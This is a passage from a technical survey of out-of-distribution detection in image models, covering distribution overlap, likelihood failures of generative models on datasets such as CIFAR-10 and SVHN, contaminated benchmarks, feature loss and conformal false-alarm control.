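The last column shows why pixel count is a poor guide to overlap. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so 3,072 pixel values provide far less evidence than 3,072 independent values would. For correlated coordinates with covariance matrix Σ, √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) replaces ‖μ‖ in the formula. If every pair of coordinates has correlation ρ and all coordinates shift equally, this replaces d with an effective dimension of d/(1+(d−1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At d = 3,072, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the effective dimension to 97. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2 and raises the overlap mass to 0.94.

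Correlation between pixels makes some differences harder to detect and others easier. Photographs vary in overall brightness, so a slight brightening of the whole picture is hard to detect. A faint checkerboard that raises half of the pixel values by 0.1 and lowers the other half is easier to detect, because correlated pixels rarely differ in that way. With a correlation of 0.5, the overlap mass for the checkerboard is about 0.0001, compared with 0.006 for independent pixels.

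### Thin surfaces and noise

Another argument against overlap starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. For example, pictures of one cup on a turntable form a curve, because only the angle varies. If ID images and outliers lie on different surfaces, their supports may intersect even though the overlap mass is zero. Two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points, and a single point has probability zero when the inputs spread continuously along each curve.

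Surfaces can also share a whole region, and then the distributions overlap. Handwritten zeros and capital Os probably overlap in this way.

Cameras and scanners add noise, and including it in the model of the data can change whether the distributions formally overlap. If we add bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to both sources, each density becomes positive everywhere, so the distributions overlap even if the surfaces are far apart. But faint noise hardly changes the overlap mass. For two parallel lines 8σ apart, with inputs spread along them in the same way, the overlap mass with noise is about 0.00006. For two segments of length L that cross at right angles, the sources mix only near the crossing, and the overlap mass is about 3.2σ/L when σ is small, or 0.003 if σ is a thousandth of L.

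Thin surfaces also make densities hard to interpret. A density on a surface and a density on the whole pixel space have different units, like grams per square metre and grams per litre. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) warns that comparing their values is not meaningful. Yet much of the debate about overlap in real images relies on densities that neural networks compute over the whole pixel space.

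### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training images

A generative model approximates the distribution of its training images, and many can compute a density, or likelihood, for any image. An old proposal for detecting outliers is to flag images with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network that turns images into bell-curve noise and computes their density from the change in volume.

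"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a house number was typically around 2^3300 times that of a CIFAR-10 test image.

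The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. After training on pictures of clothing, Glow assigned 1.83 bits per dimension to handwritten digits and 2.96 to new clothing pictures. The gap persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. The effect did not occur in reverse, as Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

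Flagging low-likelihood inputs as outliers can be much worse than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.16 for PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, with CIFAR-10 as the training distribution and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the outliers. Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number. Either the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images has a high density at house numbers, so that the two distributions overlap, or the models overestimate the density there.

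### The typical-set explanation

The argument for a high true density is that, in high dimensions, a region can have high density but contain very little probability. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. The density at the centre is about e^1536 times that of an ordinary sample, yet fewer than one sample in a trillion falls within a distance of 50 from the centre.

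Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that images of house numbers lie in a region with high density but hardly any probability. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-density is within some tolerance of its average value, the entropy. Their test computes the average negative log-density of a batch of images and flags the batch if it is too far from the training average in either direction. They set the threshold by resampling held-out in-distribution images.

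With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, where it flagged only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no test on average likelihood could separate the two reliably.

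These results are for batches, but a detector usually has to judge one image at a time. For single images, Wang and colleagues found that flagging likelihoods far from the ID median in either direction raised the AUC of PixelCNN++ on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69. When they replaced the deep network with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the images, flagging low densities gave an AUC of 0.02, and flagging unusually high or low densities gave 0.76. A different test, which predicts each pixel value from earlier ones and checks the prediction errors for correlations, reached 0.95.

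They concluded that the failure may come from the geometry of high dimensions rather than from a fault in deep networks. The experiment leaves room for doubt because a single bell curve is itself a poor model of photographs. They also acknowledged that the theorems about samples concentrating in a typical set cover only special classes of distributions, which may not include natural images.

### The case for model error

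Zhang and colleagues (2021), who also construct outliers that defeat any given score, reject the typical-set explanation. That explanation requires images of house numbers to lie inside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. No detector could then separate the two datasets perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the ID distribution, which they find implausible.

A wrong model could also detect outliers better than the true one. A model whose density is proportional to f_I/f_O ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible ranking, whereas the true density f_I generally ranks them differently. The experiment with celebrity faces, described earlier, is an example of a wrong model doing better. This cannot happen when the supports are disjoint, because the true density is then zero at every outlier and positive at ID inputs.

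They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long series of tosses is all heads, but that series is not typical, because typical series contain about 75% heads. If we replace one typical series in the set with the all-heads series, the new set is the same size and has a slightly higher probability, yet a detector based on it would accept all heads and flag the series we removed. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore not enough to make it the right definition of "normal".

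Their own explanation is that the models are wrong. They consider it reasonable, though untestable, to assume that even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never include a house number. If so, the true density at house numbers is zero, and the models overestimate it.

A model can make such an error with little effect on its samples or average log-likelihood. Suppose the ID distribution is uniform over a million pictures, and there are 10,000 outlier pictures. A model moves 1% of the probability from the ID pictures to the outliers and spreads it evenly. Each outlier now has a probability of one in a million, and each ID picture has 0.99 in a million, so every outlier ranks above every ID picture. But 99% of the model's samples are still ID pictures, and the average log-likelihood of the ID pictures falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 outlier pictures, moving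 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above the ID pictures. Zhang and colleagues find it plausible that house numbers form such a relatively small set, because there are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) supports this diagnosis. It shows that flows mostly learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose transformations not specific to the training data. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow directly to lower the density of outlier images. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that in-distribution likelihoods could stay high. The networks can therefore represent a better density, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Both experiments used outliers in training, which is not normally possible for a detector.

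### Both explanations imply a small overlap mass

Both sides agree that house numbers have little if any probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, but they disagree about whether it is exactly zero. Suppose all house numbers lie in a region to which the CIFAR-10 distribution gives probability ε. A detector that flags this region misses no house numbers and has a false-alarm rate of ε, so the overlap mass is at most ε. In the typical-set explanation ε is tiny, and for Zhang and colleagues it is zero. Their objection that overlap rules out perfect detection is correct, but the unavoidable error could be far too small to observe.

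Suppose in-distribution (ID) inputs follow N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, and outliers follow the same distribution with half the standard deviation. Both densities are positive everywhere, but their overlap mass is below 10^−148. Outliers lie about 28 from the centre and ID inputs about 55, so practically every outlier has a higher ID density than every ID input. Flagging inputs with low ID density therefore has an AUC close to 0, even though the density is exactly right. Flagging inputs within 40 of the centre makes almost no mistakes. The typical-set mechanism is therefore possible without any model error, although this example is not evidence that photographs behave this way.

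Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal by splitting the average log-likelihood of the outliers into two terms. If p is the density used for scoring and q is the outlier density, then

E_q[log p] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q).

H(q) is the entropy of the outliers, which is low when they vary little. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p describes them. When p is the true ID density, outliers have a higher average log-likelihood than ID inputs if KL(q‖p) is smaller than H(p) − H(q). In the bell-curve example, the divergence is 977 and the entropy difference is 2,129, so the outliers' average log-likelihood is higher by 1,152.

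This formula is compatible with both sides. If the true ID density is zero in any region where outliers occur with positive probability, the divergence is infinite and the reversal cannot happen. So an exact model can fail this way only if the outliers lie inside the ID support, as Zhang and colleagues say. A flow's density is positive everywhere, so its divergence can be finite and its likelihoods can reverse even when the true distributions do not overlap.

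A high density is also weak evidence of overlap because it depends on how we encode the image. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that stretching the number line can reverse which of two points has the higher density. So even an exact density model can rank outliers above ID inputs, a possibility that *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) traces to work from 2021. Re-encoding multiplies f_I and f_O by the same factor at each point, so it changes neither their ratio nor the overlap mass. It also cannot move an outlier into the ID support, which is Zhang and colleagues' reply to the argument about encoding.

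### Evidence from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, let researchers study image densities in more detail. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that favors high-density images. It produced blurry pictures and cartoons with much higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. Across 192 faces at each of seven levels of blur, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how well the picture compressed. These models thus have high-density regions that ordinary sampling almost never reaches, as the typical-set explanation requires. The results do not establish whether the true distribution has such regions too.

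In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained two networks on separate sets of images and found that they computed almost identical log-probabilities. This is some evidence that the learned densities are not accidents of the training sample. Guth and colleagues also found that the probability of an image varies greatly with its content, as does the number of dimensions in which nearby images vary. These findings count against simple versions of both high-dimensional arguments, because an unusual density is harder to recognise if in-distribution images have widely varying densities, and the images don't lie on a single thin surface if the local dimension varies.

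Networks may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not prove them right. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models, including the diffusion model from Guth and colleagues. The diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s, and both models gave simple, easily compressed images the highest densities. The researchers then retrained two of the other models, iGPT and Glow, on only the lowest-density training image. The new rankings still correlated with those from training on the full dataset, at 0.94 or higher for iGPT and 0.84 or higher for Glow.

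One picture contains almost no information about which other pictures are common, so most of this ranking must come from the networks and how they are trained. This is the best evidence so far for the model-error explanation, but Lu and colleagues did not retrain the diffusion model on one image, and DINOv2, an image-recognition network, mostly disagreed with the others on CIFAR-10. Simple pictures may also have a high density under the true distribution, in which case the networks' bias would happen to match the true densities.

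A failure can also occur with neither overlap nor model error if the score is something other than density. Many diffusion-based detectors add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and flag the image if the result is far from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, analyse this reconstruction error for an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all ID images that could have produced the noisy one. The average error on outliers exceeds the average error on ID inputs by

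U_O − U_I + M.

U_O and U_I are the errors that remain when outliers and in-distribution (ID) inputs each have their own ideal denoiser, and M ≥ 0 is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on outliers. If outliers are so much easier to denoise that U_O − U_I + M is negative, they look more normal than the ID inputs.

For example, let ID inputs be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let every outlier be 0. Under heavy noise, the ideal denoiser can't distinguish −1 from 1 and returns something close to 0. Its squared error is near 1 for ID inputs and near 0 for outliers, although the supports are disjoint and a perfect detector exists. To reduce such failures, Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the image. The combination raised the average AUC by about six percentage points over the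 strongest earlier methods.

Density may work better in coordinates other than pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on an image classifier's features, and its density had an AUC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 0.73 with the roles swapped. They prove that ranking by ID density is optimal if the outliers are uniform over the region where the ID density is positive, because the likelihood ratio is then proportional to f_I. Images drawn uniformly from pixel space look like static, not like house numbers. Using density as the score is therefore a guess about how the outliers are distributed, and the guess depends on the coordinates.

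### Outliers close to the training distribution

Images of house numbers differ from images of animals in thousands of pixels, much like the bell curves shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate. The argument that high dimensions remove overlap depends on the difference in each coordinate staying the same size as the number of coordinates grows. But a domain space may also contain outliers much closer to the ID data.

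If the space allows every non-zero shift μ, it includes shifts of length 0.01, for which the overlap mass is 0.996 in any dimension. A shift of 0.1 in one of the independent coordinates gives an overlap mass of 0.96, however many coordinates there are. The worst-case excess for a pair is at least half its overlap mass, which approaches 1 as the shift shrinks. So when α is unknown, no learner can guarantee an excess below ½ over the whole family, and flipping a coin for each input achieves ½.

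It is also possible for only some of the outliers to be close to the ID data. If a camera fault leaves 30% of pictures unchanged, the distributions of faulty-camera pictures and normal pictures overlap with a mass of at least 0.3 at any resolution.

Detection can still fail when a designer excludes outliers very close to the ID data as unimportant, even if every remaining pair of distributions has a small overlap mass. In 3,072 dimensions, a shift of length 5.54 in any direction has an overlap mass of only 0.006, so a detector built for a known direction would make very few mistakes. Averaged over all directions, however, the outliers are spread evenly around the centre, and only their distance from it distinguishes them from ID inputs. The squared distance averages 3,072 for ID inputs and 3,103 for outliers, with a standard deviation of nearly 80 for both. For any detector, the false-alarm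 rate and the average miss rate therefore add up to more than 0.8, compared with 0.006 for the best detector when the direction is known.

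## Do real benchmarks and learned features show overlap?

Nobody knows the densities for two collections of photographs, so their overlap mass can't be calculated from a formula as it can for two bell curves. The evidence has to come from detectors' scores and people's judgements about individual pictures.

### Near and far outliers

Researchers sort benchmark tasks by how closely the outliers resemble the ID data. In a far-OOD task, such as CIFAR-10 photographs against MNIST digits, the datasets differ in both subject and style. In a near-OOD task, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they have a similar style or related subjects. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) explains that OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, also classifies house numbers, textures and places as far-OOD for CIFAR-10.

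Fang and colleagues define a far-OOD task as one in which the two supports lie more than some fixed distance apart, which rules out overlap. They say some near-OOD tasks may meet the definition of overlap, in which case the impossibility theorems would apply, and they call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. They infer this possible overlap from the resemblance between the datasets and do not measure it in any of them. They also use "near" loosely, since their examples include MNIST digits against pictures of clothing, which a person would rarely confuse.

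Current scores differ between the two kinds of task. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports the results below for a detector built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The miss rate, which benchmark papers call FPR95, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold gives 5% false alarms.

| ID data | Outliers | Kind | AUC | Miss rate | Overlap mass at most about |
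|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.918 | 37.3% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | far | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 0.842 | 60.1% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | far | 0.9997 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | near | 0.842 | 60.9% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | Textures | far | 0.967 | 18.2% | 0.23 |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and NINCO is a set of outliers that its makers checked by hand.

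Extra training data can narrow the gap. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a method that also trains on a separate set of outliers averaged an AUC of 0.956 on near outliers and 0.970 on far ones, according to *AOE* (2026).

### What a score can show

The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the overlap mass V, ignoring sampling error. It is the smaller of the two earlier limits, which are √(2(1−a)) for an AUC of a, and the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

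These are only upper limits, because a low score can come from a poor detector as well as from overlapping distributions. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.901 on CIFAR-10 against MNIST for one common method, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's features (the numbers a network computes just before its final answer) lie from the average for the nearest ID class, relative to their usual spread. The CLIP detector separates the same two datasets almost perfectly, so the weaker score cannot be due to overlap.

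Some detectors do worse on far outliers than on near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists a detector that, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, has AUCs of 0.78 and 0.82 on the two near datasets and 0.76 to 0.79 on the four far ones.

A perfect score cannot rule out overlap either, because it shows only that the overlap mass is small. If one outlier in a million comes from the ID source, the overlap mass is at least one in a million, which is enough for the impossibility theorems to apply. But a test set of 10,000 outliers has a 99% chance of containing no outliers from that source.

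Without further assumptions, finite samples may not be enough to distinguish complete overlap from none. Suppose there are a trillion possible pictures. In one case, both sources draw uniformly from all of them, so the overlap mass is 1. In the other, someone divides the pictures at random into two halves and gives each source its own half, so the overlap mass is 0. If we draw 10,000 pictures from each source, the chance that any picture appears twice is about 1 in 5,000 in both cases. When no picture repeats, the samples have the same distribution in both cases, so no test can tell the cases apart. To estimate overlap from samples, we have to assume some regularity, for example that similar pictures have similar likelihood ratios.

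### Outlier test sets that contain familiar objects

Some benchmark scores are low because the test set is wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the outlier sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. They counted an image as an outlier only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones. In three of the sets, more than half of the remaining images contained an ImageNet object:

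| Outlier set | Images that contain an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole categories, such as the "hayfield" category in Places, which overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". Others affect single images, such as a picture of the sky with a plane in it, or a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra.

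Such errors penalise good detectors. One strong network recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a miss. A weaker network recognised nothing in the image and flagged it, which the benchmark counted as correct. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector apparently missed contained ID objects. Removing the contaminated images cut the miss rate by more than half in some cases.

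The overlap mass between Places and ImageNet is at most about 0.30, again ignoring sampling error. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong network, and the best one had a miss rate of 25% on Places. Adding the 5% false alarm rate gives the bound of 0.30. If the contaminated images were distributed exactly like ImageNet images, the overlap mass would be about 0.6, but a detector with 5% false alarms would then accept 95% of those images and have a miss rate of at least 57%.

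That detector must have flagged more than half of the images that contain ID objects. It could because a hayfield in a collection of landscapes doesn't look like a typical ImageNet picture of hay. A test set can therefore have many wrong labels but much less overlap.

Overlap can also result from the way a researcher splits a dataset. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the outliers even though the training data included memos. The outliers therefore overlapped the training distribution, and a detector had an AUC of 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.911. A classifier with access to the labels had separated memos from the other documents perfectly even before the correction, so the documents themselves were not ambiguous.

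Careful collection can prevent most contamination. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a set of 3.1 million images taken under controlled conditions. Human inspectors checked 63,936 of them and found unexpected objects in 25.

### Mistakes, definitions and real overlap

Overlap in the sense of the theorems remains even after someone corrects the labelling mistakes and settles what counts as an outlier, because the same image can come from either the training distribution or the outlier distribution.

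STL-10, another collection of photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. All of STL-10 counts as outliers if "outlier" means a picture from another collection, but only about a tenth does if it means an unfamiliar object. Balachandran uses the first definition, and the best of the ID-only detectors had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.80 on two networks. These AUCs measure how well the detector separates the two collections, not how well it detects unfamiliar objects.

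Images with several objects raise the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes, so the picture is ID by their rule but would be an outlier if only the main object counted. Class names can also be unclear. ImageNet's orangutan class lists both the general name and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first but not the second. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review of 269 ImageNet classes, mostly wild animals, in which researchers working with ecologists found that many classes were ambiguous or overlapped and put the rate of wrong labels at 12%.

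If a rule determines whether each possible picture shows an ID object, and both sources obey that rule, then no picture can come from both. The overlap mass is therefore zero, however similar the two kinds of picture look. Overlap requires a picture whose status depends on something outside it, such as what the writer of a round stroke meant. For example, elephant seals are outliers for ImageNet and sea lions are not. One difference is that sea lions have visible ears, so a photograph of a distant animal with its head out of view might show either.

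Rozumnyi and colleagues found 980 ImageNet validation images, about 2% of the set, that remained ambiguous between ID and outlier. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They identified 655 images as true outliers and 962 as ID, which left the 980 ambiguous ones.

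Those 980 images are the best candidates for real overlap, but they don't prove it. Some were corrupted or showed no object, and an expert might be able to identify others. Overlap would also require the outlier source to produce the same pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues left these images out of their experiments, just as Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of NINCO. Excluding them makes sense for comparing detectors fairly, but it removes the inputs on which real overlap would appear. A high score on a cleaned benchmark is therefore weak evidence about overlap in practice.

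The 655 true outliers are very hard to detect. People had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes, and the best ordinary detector missed 64% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. They make up 1.3% of a collection that researchers treat as purely in-distribution.

Most of those misses are not due to overlap. Another type of detector compares an image with the names of the ID classes and a list of other names. When the list contained the correct names of the outliers, the best network missed 6% of them. This limits the overlap mass to about 0.11, though the limit is optimistic because the names came from the test images. With names generated by a language model, the best miss rate was 51%. The networks had enough information to recognise most of these outliers, but the detectors had no information about which outliers would appear.

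### How features create overlap

Most detectors use a network's features rather than raw pixels, and those features may leave out the information that separates ID inputs from outliers.

Let φ be the function that turns an input into features. For any set B of feature values, the probability that an ID input's features fall in B is D_I(φ⁻¹(B)), where φ⁻¹(B) is the set of inputs that φ sends into B. The same holds for outliers. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore

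D_I(φ⁻¹(B)) − D_O(φ⁻¹(B)) ≤ TV(D_I, D_O),

because φ⁻¹(B) is just one of the events over which the total variation distance takes the largest difference. Taking the largest value over all B shows that the features' total variation distance is no greater than the inputs'. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The overlap mass is one minus that distance, so features can preserve or increase it but never reduce it.

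In an extreme example, every input is a pair (a, b), where a is uniform on [0, 1] for both ID inputs and outliers, and b is 0 for ID inputs and 1 for outliers. The supports are disjoint, and a detector that uses b makes no mistakes. Suppose an ID input belongs to one class if a is below ½ and to a second class otherwise. A classifier needs only a, so training may well produce features that drop b. If they do, the ID and outlier feature distributions are identical, the overlap mass rises from 0 to 1, and no detector that uses these features can do better than guessing.

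The impossibility theorem can also apply to inputs that do not overlap if their features do. If the designer fixes the features in advance and wants only to separate ID inputs from outliers, H contains only rules that depend on a. As long as these include the two trivial rules, Lemma 1 applies to the feature distributions, and detection is unlearnable if the outlier share α is unknown. The error from dropping b counts as excess risk only if H also includes rules that use b.

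Real networks rarely discard information so cleanly. A network might give every possible image a slightly different feature vector, and then the features would create no overlap. The rule needed to separate the two sources might still be too complex for anyone to find. Experiments therefore measure how well particular kinds of rules separate the features, not the features' overlap mass.

### Features trained only to separate known classes

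Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the loss of information is a basic flaw of detectors built on classifiers. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Detectors that use its features can test whether an input has unusual features, and detectors that use its confidence can test whether the network has low confidence in the label. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from another distribution.

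One small experiment used a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. With dogs as outliers, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A plot of the features showed the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. But the plot has only two dimensions, so by the data-processing inequality it can show more overlap than the full features have.

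A larger test paired four ImageNet-trained networks with several sets of outliers. For each pair, a linear classifier was trained on the network's features of both ID images and outliers, then tested on new images. This classifier is called an oracle because it sees outliers during training, which a normal detector never does. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets from the ID images. In a later comparison, the largest network had been trained on internet-scale data, and its oracle still had an AUC below 0.95.

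The oracle's AUC is only a lower limit on the best AUC the features allow, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space and a curved one might separate the features better. 1 minus the oracle's AUC may therefore overstate the unavoidable error. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any method based on the features, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

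Noisy feature directions are a second source of error, separate from overlap. Some directions in feature space separate the outliers from the ID data, while others only add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose which directions to keep, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so the right choice depends on the outlier distribution, which is unknown.

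Detectors based on confidence can also mistake normal images for outliers, because a network can be unsure about a normal image. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used only such pictures as the ID data, the AUC against a set of outliers fell to about 0.6. Detectors also often mistook outliers for normal images. Averaged over 14 networks and three sets of outliers, a detector based on the network's highest class probability missed 66.5% of outliers when 5% of ID images were wrongly flagged.

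Adding an "outlier" class to the network helps only if the training outliers resemble the outliers it encounters later. In one experiment, the ID classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Balachandran calls the argument complementary to his own work and reports a similar gap. Over 19 uncontaminated tests on images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with examples of the outliers reached AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors trained only on ID data usually did worse, especially on near outliers. In a separate test with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.953 and the better of two ID-only detectors reached 0.635. The lower score alone is consistent with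 an overlap mass of up to about 0.85, but the higher score limits it to about 0.31 for the features and therefore also for the images. Most of the ID-only detector's poor performance comes from not knowing what the outliers look like.

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have better features for detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network. Average detection performance rose with classification accuracy at first and then fell.

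The loss of information may be worst when all the training images are of one kind. A network that diagnoses diseases from X-rays doesn't need to encode whether its input is an X-ray, since every training image is one. This information corresponds to b in the example of the pairs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that training removes such information completely if it follows the information bottleneck principle, which keeps only what the labels require. Real training may not follow that principle exactly.

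A second network with broader features can restore some of what is missing, but it may not help with unfamiliar classes from the same domain. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a "teacher" network used to guide training was also tested as a detector. It missed 1% of outliers from other domains and 81% of outliers from held-out classes in the same domain. The paper attributes the difficulty of the second task to features that the held-out classes share with the training classes. It does not test whether a detector that had seen the held-out classes could separate them from the training classes, so the 81% may reflect a poor choice of distance measure as well as feature overlap.

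## What can be guaranteed when overlap is allowed?

A designer who cannot rule out overlap can still limit the false-alarm rate, because that rate depends only on the training distribution, from which the learner has samples. Any guarantee about missed outliers requires extra information about the outliers or a different goal.

### Controlling false alarms

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any score into a test with a chosen false-alarm rate. Suppose a network scores images, with lower scores for images that look less like digits. We set aside 19 digits that played no part in training the network and compute their scores. For a new image, we count how many of the 19 have the same score or a lower one, add 1, and divide by 20. With n such calibration inputs and a score s, this gives the conformal p-value

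p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1).

If two of the 19 digits score lower than the new image, its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. If none does, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. To limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, we flag images with a p-value of at most 0.05, here those that score lower than all 19 digits.

This works because a new digit and the 19 calibration digits are 20 draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new digit has a 1/20 chance of scoring lowest. Ties only make a false alarm less likely. The argument assumes nothing about the outliers or the quality of the network, so it holds under overlap. It requires the calibration inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *ConfHit* (2026), which builds on the same p-values, also requires the score to be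 trained independently of both. If the office buys a new scanner that changes how digits look, the guarantee won't hold until someone collects new calibration digits.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set may be higher. With 19 calibration digits and a continuous score, the actual rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 digits, its standard deviation is only about 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that makes the p-values valid for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, at all thresholds at once. For 1,000 calibration inputs and a proportion of 90%, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs.

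### Controlling the share of false alarms among flagged inputs

When outliers are rare, most flagged inputs can be ID even if the false-alarm rate is low. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, limits the expected proportion of ID inputs among those flagged. For a batch of m test inputs and a chosen level q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The expected proportion is at most (1−α)q, where α is the outlier share in the batch. The procedure does not require knowing α or the outlier distribution.

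The procedure can meet this limit by flagging nothing. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 100 were AI-written. Suppose q is 0.1 and there are 999 human-written calibration essays. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure can't flag any essays unless at least 100 have that p-value. About 10 human-written essays will have it by chance, so about 90 of the 100 AI-written essays must score below every calibration essay. If fewer do, the procedure will usually flag nothing.

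### Why this says nothing about misses

A score that ignores the image and returns a random number also satisfies these guarantees. At a threshold of 0.05, it flags 5% of digits and 5% of letters. A better score may flag many more letters, but ID data can't show how many.

In the earlier example, where the outliers lie in an unknown half of [0, 1], suppose the detector's score leads it to flag the lowest 5% of ID inputs. It catches 10% of the outliers if they are on the left and none if they are on the right. The p-values are equally valid in both cases.

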